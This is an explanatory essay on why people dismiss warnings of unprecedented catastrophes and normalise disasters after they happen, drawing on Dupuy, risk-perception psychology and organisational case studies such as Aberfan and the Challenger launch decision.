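# Public reactions to speculative catastrophic risks: dismissal before the event and normalisation after it

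## The pattern and the terms needed to discuss it

A speculative catastrophic risk is a possible disaster of very large scale that has no close precedent, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. The atomic bomb was one before 1945, and the loss of human control over artificial intelligence is one now. People often dismiss warnings about such disasters as far-fetched. If the disaster happens, they tend to call it inevitable, and in time they treat it as an ordinary part of life. Psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and philosophers have each described parts of this pattern, but they disagree on how common it is and how often people are wrong to dismiss a warning.

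The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy described the pattern especially bluntly in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he gave at Stanford University in 2005. Before a catastrophe, he argues, people do not believe that it will happen, even when they have every reason to know that it will. Once it has happened, it seems to them part of the normal order of things: "Its very reality renders it banal." As evidence of this, he cites the United States after 11 September 2001, where, he writes, the authorities had to remind citizens of the gravity of the attacks within a month so that the desire for justice and revenge would not slacken. This is weak evidence, because a government on its way to war has reasons to keep anger high whether or not it is fading. His better example is one man's memory of the start of the First World War.

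### Bergson in August 1914

The French philosopher Henri Bergson was a boy during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, and for the next twelve or fifteen years he and his contemporaries thought another war was imminent. Later, war with Germany seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". It remained an abstract idea until 4 August 1914, when he opened a newspaper and read that Germany had declared war on France. He was horrified, and he thought that even a victorious war would be a catastrophe, but he was most struck by how easily the war had passed from the abstract to the concrete, with "so little fuss".

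Dupuy explains this through Bergson's theory of possibility. Bergson argued that things become possible only when they become real, and that people afterwards project the possibility back into the past. This reverses the common-sense view that things are first possible and that some of them then become real. *Bergson on Possibility and Novelty* (Sinclair, 2014) recounts Bergson's example that conceiving *Hamlet* completely before Shakespeare wrote it would already have meant writing it. Dupuy applies the idea to destruction. On his account, the terrorists of 2001 created the possibility of their attack together with the attack. This makes prevention difficult, because people must believe a disaster is possible before it occurs, but it becomes possible only when it occurs.

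Dupuy's account works better as a description of how the future feels than as an argument that nobody could have acted. As Sinclair notes, Bergson also accepted a plainer sense of "possible", in which a thing is possible if no insurmountable obstacle stands in its way. In that sense *Hamlet* was possible in 1550 and war was possible in 1913. Prevention requires only this kind of possibility, since an engineer can build a dyke without picturing the flood in every detail. Bergson gave a psychological explanation for his calm. He thought that when fear would otherwise paralyse a person, a sense of familiarity arises and leaves him able to do his duty. Institutions did not share his disbelief. The French and German general staffs had mobilisation plans ready in 1914, after years of preparing for a war that Bergson could not make real to himself.

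### Knowing and believing

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy argues that people can be certain of something and still be unable to believe it, because the information never becomes part of the beliefs they live by. He therefore thinks the precautionary principle addresses the wrong obstacle. In the version he quotes from the Maastricht treaty, a lack of certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures against grave and irreversible damage to the environment. This assumes the usual explanation for inaction, which is that the authorities did not know enough. Dupuy cites an unnamed English researcher's finding that a community admits a risk to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. If that is right, people fail to believe in a risk because of what believing in it would mean for them, and more research will not help much. Dupuy's remedy is to think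 of the disaster as already fixed in the future and to look back from it.

In 1942 Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish resistance, secretly entered the Warsaw ghetto and the Izbica transit camp to tell Allied leaders what the Germans were doing to the Jews of Poland. When he told Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court, Frankfurter answered that he could not believe him. The Polish ambassador protested that the justice was calling Karski a liar. Frankfurter denied it: "I only said that I cannot believe him, and there is a difference." Karski's recollections appear in *The Difference between Knowing and Believing*, a school reading from Facing History & Ourselves.

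Many philosophers would find this puzzling, because the standard definition of knowledge requires belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested whether ordinary speakers agree. They gave passers-by on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus one short story each, and asked either whether the main character knew a certain fact or whether the character believed it. Across five stories, 77% of respondents said the character knew and 41% said the character believed. In one story, a student who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death panics in an examination, thinks she is guessing, and writes the right year; 87% said she knew it and 37% said she believed it. The story closest to Dupuy's subject supported him less. A husband with ample evidence of his wife's affair insists that the marriage is sound; 87% said he knew about the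 affair and 67% said he believed it was happening, a gap too small to be statistically significant with thirty people answering each question.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, replied that "believe" can mean either consciously endorsing a thought or having information available in the mind, which they call dispositional belief. The panicking student still has the information, but her panic hides it, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck. When they reworded the questions to bring out the dispositional meaning, the result reversed.

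Dupuy's claim can survive this correction, which also makes it easier to test. People may remember a warning and agree with it when asked, yet never think of it when they make plans. Norgaard, in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, observed something like this in a rural community in western Norway. The residents were well informed and worried about global warming, but in daily life they did not wonder whether farming would change or whether their grandchildren would ski on real snow. "We live in one way, and we think in another," a teacher told her. Norgaard calls this a double reality.

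In *Catastrophes and Time*, the philosopher Paul Dumouchel treats an expectation as something an action implies, so someone who sits down on a chair expects it to hold. This gives an observer a way to tell a belief that guides conduct from stored information. By this standard, a government's expectations show in what it pays for and practises. But conduct is imperfect evidence. People go back to live where landslides or eruptions have already destroyed homes, and Dumouchel grants that many of them do so because they have few other places to go, whatever they believe about the danger.

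Dismissal here is a broad term for treating a warning as not worth acting on, whether by disbelieving it, ridiculing it or leaving it unexamined. NCSE's *Against Denial* summarises the sociologist Stanley Cohen's distinction between literal denial (it is not happening), interpretive denial (it is not what you think) and implicatory denial, in which people reject the implications of what is happening and their own responsibility for it. Frankfurter's answer comes nearest to literal denial. Norgaard's Norwegians accepted the facts, so their case is closer to implicatory denial, which would be easy to miss in a survey that asked only whether people thought the danger was real.

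### Three meanings of normalisation

Normalisation is the process by which an event once thought extraordinary becomes an ordinary part of life. The word covers emotional adjustment, a changed sense of what is usual, and exceptional measures becoming routine. These can occur separately, and much of the confusion about whether people "got used to" a disaster comes from failing to distinguish them.

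Emotional adjustment is the loss of fear or shock. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, on whom Norgaard draws, used the term "psychic numbing" for the state of Hiroshima survivors. He later extended it to everyone who lives with nuclear weapons, knowing that life could end at any moment and carrying on as usual. Bergson's account of reading the newspaper suggests that some adjustment can happen within minutes.

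Dumouchel defines a catastrophe as an event that breaks the expectations by which people organise their lives: the trains do not run, the house is gone, nobody knows where the next meal will come from. Over time, people's sense of what is usual changes. They form new expectations, often more limited ones, and can plan again, even if they do not think the new situation fair or good. Dumouchel argues that the number of deaths does not settle what counts as a catastrophe, and gives yearly road deaths of about 30,000 in the European Union and 37,000 in the United States. Both figures are well above the toll of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which left more than 18,000 people dead and 2,000 missing. Most people regard road deaths as inevitable, but they would call it a disaster if a year's worth happened in a single week.

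Exceptional measures become routine when officials keep renewing them. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US president declared a national emergency, which continues only if the president extends it each year. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), dated 29 August 2025, extended it on the ground that the terrorist threat continues. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the renewals had reached a quarter of a century by September 2026. It is hard to tell from these renewals whether Americans still fear terrorism, because an emergency power can last with or without the fear that produced it.

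### From warning to preparation

The pattern has seven steps: a warning, its dismissal, the event, alarm, hindsight, the fading of alarm, and an effect on preparation for the next danger. Real cases skip or repeat steps, and each step has its own terms.

People who hear a warning want to know how likely the disaster is. Some dangers have a record to consult. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth, and historians can count pandemics. Both are low-probability, high-impact events, meaning that they are unlikely in any one year but very harmful if they happen. A speculative catastrophe has no such record. Dupuy invokes the distinction that the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight proposed independently in 1921 between risk, which can be quantified from observed frequencies, and uncertainty, which cannot. Since the 1950s, decision theorists in the tradition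 of Leonard Savage have removed this distinction by letting a person assign a subjective probability to anything. Dupuy objects that this treats a guess about a unique event like a measured frequency. Without a record, the listener lacks a base rate for the disaster, which is how often it happens in general, before anyone considers particular evidence. The listener may still have a base rate for warnings. Most adults have lived through false alarms, warnings that no disaster followed, and can reasonably ask why the latest one should be different.

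Organisations can also discount danger when no one has warned them of it. In the normalisation of deviance, an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards because none of them has yet caused a disaster. This happens before a disaster and is distinct from the normalisation that follows one.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. A warning shot causes limited harm and shows that a larger danger is real. Political scientists use "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that brings a problem onto the political agenda. A near miss that nobody hears about cannot do this. People fear a dread risk, one that could kill many at once and seems beyond their control, more than its death toll alone would explain. Media, groups and institutions can also make a danger seem larger or smaller than experts judge it,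 which researchers call the social amplification and attenuation of risk.

Once alarmed, people look for who should have known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Dupuy similarly observes that people find it natural to think a personal tragedy was bound to happen, although they did not think it inevitable beforehand. Psychologists can measure hindsight bias by comparing estimates made with and without knowledge of the outcome, but Dupuy's claim is about how people conceive of time, and no experiment tests it as directly. The alarm then fades. How this affects preparation depends on what remains, since a law or a stockpile may long outlast the fear.

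### What would count against the pattern

Dupuy drew his pattern from disasters that happened, and any collection of famous ignored warnings has the same selection bias. A fair test also has to include warnings about disasters that did not happen.

Warnings that people heeded in time are the hardest to find. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Dupuy quotes, thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out less badly than they foretold: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Dupuy accepts that successful prevention looks useless afterwards, an effect that others call the preparedness paradox. If so, the best counterexamples to his claim that people do not believe in catastrophes beforehand tend to be missing from the record he relies on. To recover them, a historian needs independent evidence that the danger was real and that the measures made the difference, because otherwise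 any false alarm could be counted as a successful prevention.

Dismissals that proved correct also count against the pattern, or at least against the tone in which people usually describe it. Whether a dismissal was a mistake depends on how one judges decisions. Dupuy imagines an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are black. Betting on black is right, even if a white ball comes out. He contrasts this with a man who drives home drunk and either kills a child at a crossing or does not. Law and morality judge the man differently depending on the outcome, although his conduct was the same. Dupuy thinks humanity's choices about dangerous technology are like the drunk driver's, so only the outcome can settle whether they were right. That standard is useless for deciding whether to act on a warning today, because the outcome is not yet known. The urn example gives a more workable test, which is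 whether the evidence available at the time justified dismissing the warning.

The remaining counterexamples are events that changed conduct permanently. These can be hard to classify. The American emergency of 2001, for example, has lasted for 25 years, so it is both a permanent change and a routine. A theory that counts every lapse as forgetting and every lasting measure as normalisation can never be proved wrong. The useful distinction is whether the measure still serves its purpose. A safety rule that still prevents accidents after everyone has stopped thinking about the disaster behind it is evidence against the pattern, however ordinary the rule has become.

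## How people judge dangers they have never experienced

Most people who dismiss a warning have never experienced the disaster it describes, and this lack of experience can mislead them even if they reason well. Suppose a disaster has the same chance p of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of n years without it is then (1 − p)^n. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of 30 years without the disaster is 0.99^30, or about 74%. A person would have to live 69 years to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, about 92% of people who lived to 80 would never see it.

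Years without a disaster give people some evidence about how likely it is. If the yearly risk were 10%, only about 4% of people would go 30 years without experiencing the disaster, so someone who has done so can reasonably doubt that the risk is that high. But the chance of going 30 years without one is 74% at a yearly risk of 1% and 97% at 0.1%, so the same experience hardly helps to distinguish these two risks. For local disasters, people can also learn from others' experience. Most householders have never had a fire, but many know someone who has. If a disaster would strike everyone at once and has not yet happened, nobody has experience of it to share.

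### Odds that people read and odds that they live with

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Doctors know the same statistic, but few have ever seen such a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, suggest that this difference in experience is one reason why doctors and parents disagree about vaccination. They tested the idea on 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, who chose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each press showed a random outcome from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

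One of the six problems resembles a decision about precautions. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% risk of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn from experience and too much when they read a description. One of the six differences was not statistically significant.

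The students who pressed buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. Small samples tend to under-represent rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which something happens 10% of the time, about 392 of them will see it fewer than the expected two times, and about 323 will see it more than twice. In the precaution problem, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than its true odds implied gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to their later draws, which seldom include a rare event. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

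The button-pressers may have misjudged what they saw, or they may never have seen the loss. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It concluded that unlucky or small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience. In about a third of trials, people had missed at least one possible outcome. But a gap remained even when the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true ones, so not knowing the odds was only part of the cause. The average gap was about 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, which was much smaller than in the first experiment. When one option was safe and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points, and it widened as the rare outcome became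 rarer. When both options were risky, it was far smaller, and almost nil on one measure. Choices about protection are usually between a safe option and a risky one, since a person either pays a known cost now or takes a chance.

People often know a real hazard from both description and experience. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev (2024) reports an experiment in which participants chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 shekel and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which cost the same on average. They could see the odds throughout. The share choosing the gamble rose from 49% before any feedback to 65% after five rounds with feedback, so a few rounds without a loss were enough to change the choice. Erev describes the participants as behaving as if they believed that "it won't happen to me".

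Suffering a loss does not reliably restore caution at once. In experiments with 100 rounds of choice, participants were least likely to respond sensibly to a rare, extreme outcome three rounds after it and most likely to do so 11 to 16 rounds after it. Erev's explanation is that people look for the most similar moments in their past. Someone who has just suffered a loss has few of these to draw on, perhaps five, compared with 44 for someone in a calm stretch. The rounds were seconds apart and involved small sums, so the results don't show how long societies take to recover from disasters. They are evidence against the idea that people always overreact to the most recent event.

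### What comes to mind

People rarely count past cases, even when there are some. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one study they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Ease of recall is usually a fair guide, since common things are easier to remember, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

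People cannot recall examples of a disaster that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. If they can think of no reasonable story, they judge the event impossible or very unlikely, and if one comes easily, they judge it probable. Tversky and Kahneman did not test this speculation, but a later experiment gives it some support. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine one candidate or the other winning, and they then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely.

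The stories that people construct are also likely to be too simple. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to hold most factors fixed, to vary only the obvious ones and, in a conflict, to credit an opponent with less initiative than themselves. This matters when the danger is an enemy with his own plans. They also quote the geographer Robert Kates, whose 1962 study of people living on flood plains found them "very much prisoners of their experience". Although the residents knew that floods happen, they had trouble imagining one unlike those they had seen, and the largest recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about.

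If people judged danger only by availability, meaning how easily examples come to mind, they would overestimate the dangers that get the most news coverage. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) seemed to find this pattern in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes, and concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimate quiet ones such as diabetes. Newspapers had the same slant, giving homicide 15 times as much space as suicide, which killed more people.

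The evidence that newspapers overreport dramatic deaths has held up better than the evidence that people overestimate them. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original American data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates were biased in the same direction only in the American data. Taken together, the three data sets gave moderate evidence that people had no such bias. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur infers that people can discount examples they don't trust as evidence.

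Pachur studied only familiar causes of death, but this result may also apply to new dangers. If people trust the experience of their own circle over what they read, they will give little weight to a catastrophe that has killed nobody they know, however many articles they have seen about it. News can still change how much they worry, which is separate from how they estimate death rates.

### One's own chances

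People may accept that a danger is real but think it is less likely to affect them than others. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, which could not be true of the whole group. This seems to be partly because people know their own precautions and forget that others take them too. In a second study, some students listed the factors they thought would affect their own chances. Other students who read these lists became less optimistic, but the bias did not disappear.

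Measurements of people's optimism about their own risk are less reliable than they look when the event is rare. If one house in a hundred stands in the path of a landslide and bears almost all of a town's risk, the owners of the other ninety-nine are right to say that their risk is below average. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that this kind of arithmetic, together with the limits of the answer scales, can make people with no bias appear optimistic. Optimism about oneself also explains indifference to the end of civilisation less well than it explains neglected smoke alarms, because a danger such as full-scale nuclear war would reach everyone, including people who expect to be luckier than their neighbours.

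### Stating the risk over a longer period

A risk that looks negligible on any one occasion can be considerable over a lifetime, so one way to make people take it seriously is to tell them the lifetime figure. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, examine what leads people to protect themselves against severe losses from rare hazards. In an experiment they had published in 1978, they told some drivers that about one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. They told others what this comes to over the 40,000 or so trips of a driving life, which is a 1% chance of being killed and a 33% chance of a disabling injury. Of the drivers who heard the lifetime figures, 39% expected to use seat belts more, compared with 10% of those who heard the figures for one trip.

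These were intentions, and drivers who mean to buckle up may not do so. The effect might also fade over uneventful rounds, as caution did among Erev's participants. But in six experiments with real stakes on insurance-like choices, reported in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther found that stating the cumulative risk still raised protection when people chose repeatedly and saw the results. Stating the cumulative risk is therefore one of the better-supported ways of countering neglect.

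Converting a yearly risk into a risk over decades requires a yearly figure, and a speculative catastrophe has none that everyone accepts. Over 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 5%, and one of 1% to about 39%. Experts who differ tenfold about the yearly risk will still be far apart after the conversion, and a listener who distrusts the yearly estimate has no more reason to trust the larger number.

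### Dread, unfamiliarity and neglect of the odds

Some rare dangers frighten people far more than the death toll warrants, although the evidence so far suggests they underrate such dangers. In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate how risky various hazards were and to score them on a series of other scales. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale that measured an undesirable quality, while X-rays and ordinary electric power, which are related technologies, did much better. Across 30 hazards, the researchers could predict laypeople's risk ratings almost perfectly from how much they dreaded each hazard and how deadly they thought an accident would be. When researchers repeated the exercise almost forty years later with a varied group of US residents, the hazards ranked in practically the same order.

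Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) grouped the scales used to rate hazards under two headings, dread and unfamiliarity. According to Sacramento State's *Honors 101* course notes, a hazard scores high on dread if people see it as involuntary, fatal, unfairly distributed, hard to reduce, dangerous to future generations and able to kill many at once. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, invisible to those exposed, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Most speculative catastrophes would score high on nearly all of these scales, so by this measure people should be terrified of them.

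Risk questionnaires name each hazard, so respondents have to think about it. Opinion polls on artificial intelligence work the same way. Outside the survey, nobody asks people about the hazard, and the Norwegians Norgaard studied, who worried about global warming but did not plan around it, show how much difference that can make. The ratings are therefore good evidence of what people fear when they think about a danger, but poor evidence of how often they think about it.

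Strong feelings can also make people neglect probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2002 article "Probability Neglect" argues that frightened people attend to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. Much of the support for this idea comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). People typically said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock at the same probabilities, the typical answers were $7 and $10.

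In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) had the same people make risky choices involving emotionally charged outcomes, such as the side effects of medicines, and milder ones, such as losses of money. They too concluded that people pay less attention to probability when outcomes are emotional. But both studies compare money with something else, and people may find it hard to put a price on a shock or a side effect whether or not it frightens them. There is good evidence that people respond less to the odds of such outcomes, but weaker evidence that fear is the reason.

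People who do not weigh a probability can act as if the worst were about to happen, but they can also treat a small chance as no chance. Sunstein's examples are mostly of public demand for excessive regulation. That is to be expected from someone writing about law, since courts and agencies hear from alarmed people and seldom from those who have stopped thinking about the risk.

### Does it hurt a warning to sound like fiction?

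Research on availability suggests that seeing a disaster in a film makes it seem more likely, because the film supplies a story that people would otherwise struggle to construct. Tversky and Kahneman thought many of their readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they had watched one on screen, though they were appealing to common experience and had no data. Resemblance to a film could still plausibly cause disbelief, and people who dismiss a warning sometimes say that it sounds like a film.

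Pachur's findings give some reason to doubt that it would last. In the Swiss data, the media examples people recalled included novels and films as well as news, and they did not predict how common people thought a cause of death was. The data do not separate fiction from news, though, and the causes were ordinary ones that people had other ways to judge.

The most direct evidence on whether fiction discredits warnings comes from *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change brings on an ice age within days. For *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed cinema-goers before and after they saw it. Viewers came out more worried about climate change and other environmental risks, but they thought extreme events were less likely to result from climate change and had difficulty telling the science from the drama. This fits the complaint that fiction discredits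 warnings, but it is one survey taken shortly after one film, and few films exaggerate the speed of a disaster so much. A better test would give people the same warning with and without a famous fictional counterpart and compare how much they believed it. Until such an experiment produces good results, the claim that a resemblance to science fiction makes people dismiss a danger is a reasonable guess with little support.

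### When to expect neglect and when to expect alarm

The same person can neglect one rare danger and panic about another, depending on how they encounter each. People are likely to neglect a danger when protection takes money or effort each time, the danger seldom occurs, and nobody they know has suffered from it. Neglect is even more likely if they cannot imagine how the disaster would happen. People are likely to be alarmed when they learn of a danger through words or pictures, have to decide about it once, and imagine a death they could neither choose nor control. They can shift between neglect and alarm without any change in the danger's probability. A family that reads about earthquakes may buy emergency supplies that week and let them expire over the next ten years, much as people buy flood insurance after a flood and later drop it.

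Erev, Plonsky and Roth (2020), in *Complacency, panic, and the value of gentle rule enforcement in addressing pandemics*, argue that panic and the feeling that "it won't happen to me" coexist in a population during a pandemic and together make it worse. In two experiments with 312 people, reported in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021), groups played a repeated game modelled on this problem. In the basic version, players clearly preferred the reckless option and copied recklessness from one another. People who have only read the rules on precautions will fear a rare, enormous fine more than a small, certain one. But those who break the rules week after week soon learn that the enormous fine almost never comes, so small, frequent penalties should work better on them.

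These conditions determine whether people are likely to ignore a danger or fear it, but judging whether they react too little or too much requires a standard. In the laboratory, researchers set the odds themselves, so they could say that a student who gambled had given too little weight to a 10% chance of loss. For seat belts, they had accident records. A catastrophe without precedent has neither known odds nor past records. Psychologists can show that a quiet life has taught someone to ignore such a danger, or that a vivid description has taught someone to fear it, without knowing which reaction is more accurate.

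## How organisations and publics filter out warnings

A warning can fail in an organisation even when the people who understand the danger best believe it. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck its left wing. Film showed the strike but not the damage, and within days engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. According to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008), nobody took them because the requests had not gone through the proper channels, and because the managers in charge of the mission did not think foam could seriously threaten the shuttle and worried about delays. On 1 February hot air entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

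An organisation adds steps between noticing a danger and acting on it. Someone has to write the warning down, send it to the right office and persuade a manager with other priorities. The warning can be lost at any of these steps without anyone deciding to ignore it.

### The incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave an early systematic account of how this happens in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He began with official inquiries into three accidents. According to Choo, he then analysed 84 inquiry reports that the British government published over eleven years.

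Turner divided the history of a disaster into six stages. At the start, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. An incubation period follows, often lasting years, in which events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. A precipitating event then exposes the problem, and the harm, which Turner called the onset, follows immediately. Rescue and salvage come next, when people make hurried first changes to their beliefs. In the last stage, an inquiry reports and people revise their beliefs and rules. Turner distinguished disasters from accidents by their incubation. If the only failure was a poor response to a recognised warning, he thought the result was more likely to be an accident.

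One of his three original cases was Aberfan, a mining village in South Wales. On 21 October 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid down the mountainside onto the village and its school, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Everyone in the industry knew that mining was dangerous, but they thought the danger was underground. According to AGU (2016), a post on the American Geophysical Union's blogs, a tip had already slid at Cilfynydd, about five miles away, after heavy rain in December 1939, and the official tribunal's report on Aberfan has almost 100 pages on earlier slides. In 1965 the National Coal Board, which ran the mines, sent its engineers a 1939 memorandum on sliding tips, but the tip above Aberfan stayed in use.

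Local people at Aberfan had complained about the tip, and in 1963 the borough engineer wrote to the Board about the danger to the school from tailings, the fine, wet waste that the colliery was dumping there. The Board agreed to stop dumping tailings, which eased the villagers' fears, but the rest of the tip kept growing on top of a spring. Turner called this sort of problem a decoy, because people deal with a danger they can define clearly and so overlook a larger one they can't. He also found that organisations discounted complaints from outsiders, often assuming that laypeople did not understand the hazard. The villagers were right that the tip was dangerous but partly wrong about why, which must have made them easier to dismiss.

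*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, gives four reasons why signs of danger go unnoticed. One is a combination of fixed beliefs, decoy problems and dismissed complaints. A second is that people struggle to handle information in complex situations, especially when strangers such as visitors or trespassers are on the site. A third is that precautions are out of date or unknown, so breaches pass without comment. In 1974 an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England killed 28 people. The site held more than 360,000 gallons of flammable liquids, although its licence covered only 8,500, and the inquiry still described the company as conscious of safety.

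Turner's remaining reason is a reluctance to fear the worst. Choo gives a later example, the drug company Merck. In a Merck trial published in 2000, heart attacks and strokes were four times as common among people taking the painkiller Vioxx as among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting people. Because this was possible, the company could keep treating the evidence as something other than a warning. It withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking the drug than among those taking a placebo.

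These failures come partly from the coordination that makes organisations useful. Turner thought that organisations coordinate partly by getting their decision-makers to agree to neglect the same things. A mining engineer who treated every complaint as a possible catastrophe would get no coal out. Large organisations also have the power to decide which hazards count officially, so people who see other hazards have to argue against the official definition.

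The main weakness in Turner's account is its evidence. The American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that accident investigations examine only systems that failed, and not similar ones that didn't. Plenty of collieries must have received complaints about tips that never moved. Without a count of those, nobody can say how strongly an ignored complaint predicts a disaster. Turner knew that hindsight makes signs look clearer than they were, and he warned against judging officials too harshly for missing them. Another critic, Sidney Dekker, thought that Turner still paid too much attention to the broken component. According to Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*, Dekker preferred to describe organisations as drifting away from their own safety standards while they balance competing demands. His description fits the best-documented case of a lost warning better than Turner's model does, because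 the people involved noticed the problem early and discussed it for years.

### Challenger and the moving standard

The space shuttle's booster rockets were made of steel segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments against hot gas, and each joint had two rings in case one failed. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected ignition pressure to close the joints more tightly. In a 1977 test the joint opened instead, by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol's engineers did not believe this would cause significant problems.

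Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disagreed. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of "catastrophic failure" if hot gas leaked. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one told him that the shuttle's rings seemed to be working beyond their intended design.

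In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a back-up, while noting in the same document that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first one failed after the pressure had reached about 40% of its maximum. A year later, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the worst damage inspectors ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. Nobody reported it at NASA's top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not give it a tracking number as it did other anomalies. In December 1982 Marshall accepted what Ray had been arguing for five years and removed the back-up from the classification. NASA continued to fly the shuttle even though it now officially recognised that a single failure in the joint could destroy it.

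In July 1985, after inspectors found damage to a secondary ring in another joint, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem. The project manager waived it for each flight that followed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how competent people could do this. She found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had accepted the last time. The original design had not allowed hot gas to touch the rings at all, but after a few cycles engineers considered some burning normal, and after a few more, deeper burning too, without anyone having to decide to abandon the original standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance,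 and critics now use the phrase about hospitals, airlines and AI companies.

The engineers had reasons at each step. When they found damage, they tried to explain it and fix it, for instance by changing the putty that protected the rings. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut about three times as deep as the burning had gone, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that this misused the term. Engineers build a safety factor into a bridge so it can carry more than its expected load without any damage. The rings were not supposed to burn at all, so burning a third of the way through showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

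On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous launch. Managers at Marshall challenged them. That cold flight had come back with severe damage, but a much warmer flight had also come back with damage, and the engineers could not prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers overruled them. Challenger launched the next morning and broke up 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

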